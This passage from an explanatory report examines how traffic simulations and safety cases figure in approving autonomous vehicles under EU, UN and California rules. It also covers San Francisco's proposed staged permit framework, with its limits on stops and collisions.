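But the coupling doesn't make the other drivers realistic. Foretify, a commercial platform for testing driving software, can use SUMO's default model and two others for surrounding cars. Foretellix's *Foretify's SUMO Behavioral Model Engine* notes that the platform's collision avoidance is on by default, though users can turn it off for collision tests. A car that performs well among drivers who always try to avoid it may do worse among real ones. Even with reckless simulated drivers, the number of simulated crashes can't forecast real crashes unless those drivers are reckless as often as real drivers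 are.

### What regulators ask of simulations

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated driving systems (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) accept simulation as part of the evidence. Manufacturers must show that the simulator is credible, partly by comparing its results with physical tests. United Nations guidelines similarly combine simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring after launch. In both cases, the simulation is meant to test the driving system, so a model of a city's traffic would not meet such a requirement even if it were well calibrated.

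In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, and states issue the permits. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had issued guidance but no minimum safety standards for automated driving systems.

California gives simulation a limited role. According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company applying for its first deployment permit must submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe. To change the conditions of an existing permit, it must update the safety case with data from road tests or "virtual simulation". Most companies must also drive another 25,000 test miles, so simulation can't replace their road tests. The clause on simulation doesn't set a specific accuracy test, but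 the safety case must follow relevant standards, and the DMV may consult outside experts.

Neither the DMV's summary of the rules nor the California State Assembly's overview mentions a traffic simulation of the whole fleet as a permit condition. It is harder to tell whether any regulators elsewhere require one, because they can attach conditions to individual licences. Hamburg came close with the MOIA evaluation described earlier, but that service was already running.

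California now collects more data on failures than before. Companies must report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were involved at once. But the term covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive, on site or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote employee's confirmation and then continues by itself apparently doesn't count, so the reports could miss many stops like those during the power cut.

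### San Francisco's proposed permits

SFCTA proposes five stages, with limits that loosen as a company proves itself. The proposal would need the state's support because the city has little control over autonomous vehicles. To enter a stage, a company's rate of unplanned stops lasting more than two minutes in a traffic lane could not exceed the figure in the last column.

| Stage | Maximum cars per 250,000 residents | Hours and area | Top speed | Stops per 100 million miles |
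|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | All day, few limits | 65 mph | No limit |
| Driverless pilot | 50 | Evenings, mainly quiet residential areas | 25 mph | 500,000 |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | Evenings, mainly quiet residential areas | 25 mph | 167,000 |
| Commercial 2 | 500 | Midday and evenings, outside the urban core | 35 mph | 25,000 |
| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | All day, few or no limits | 65 mph | 12,500 |

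The framework also sets limits for collisions, injuries, deaths, and obstruction of emergency crews. All the thresholds are provisional, and regulators could consider the circumstances of an incident.

The strictest limit allows a company one long stop per 8,000 miles. If all 1,593 stops during the power cut counted, they would use up the allowance for 12.7 million miles. Some may not count, because those cars may have been stuck in ordinary traffic.

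SFCTA tested the framework by simulating an imaginary company called Omicron. The program gave each car a daily mileage and drew collisions and stops at random from assumed rates, without modelling traffic. In the busiest month of the simulated decade, Omicron had about 400 stops of more than two minutes. Waymo reportedly had about four times as many during the power cut. A test that draws stops from average rates doesn't show how well the framework would work in a failure that affects the whole fleet.

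The example also shows how strongly chance affects the collision rates of small fleets. Omicron had one minor collision in its first 309,000 driverless miles. That is a rate of 324 per 100 million miles, above the limit of 132, so the company went on provisional status. A company whose true rate was exactly 132 would have about a one in three chance of at least one such collision over that distance.

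A traffic simulation could help a regulator set the fleet limits. For a city of 850,000 people, the last stage would allow 3,400 cars per company. Before approving that number, the regulator could simulate a tenth of those cars stopping at once during the evening rush and check whether fire engines could still get through.
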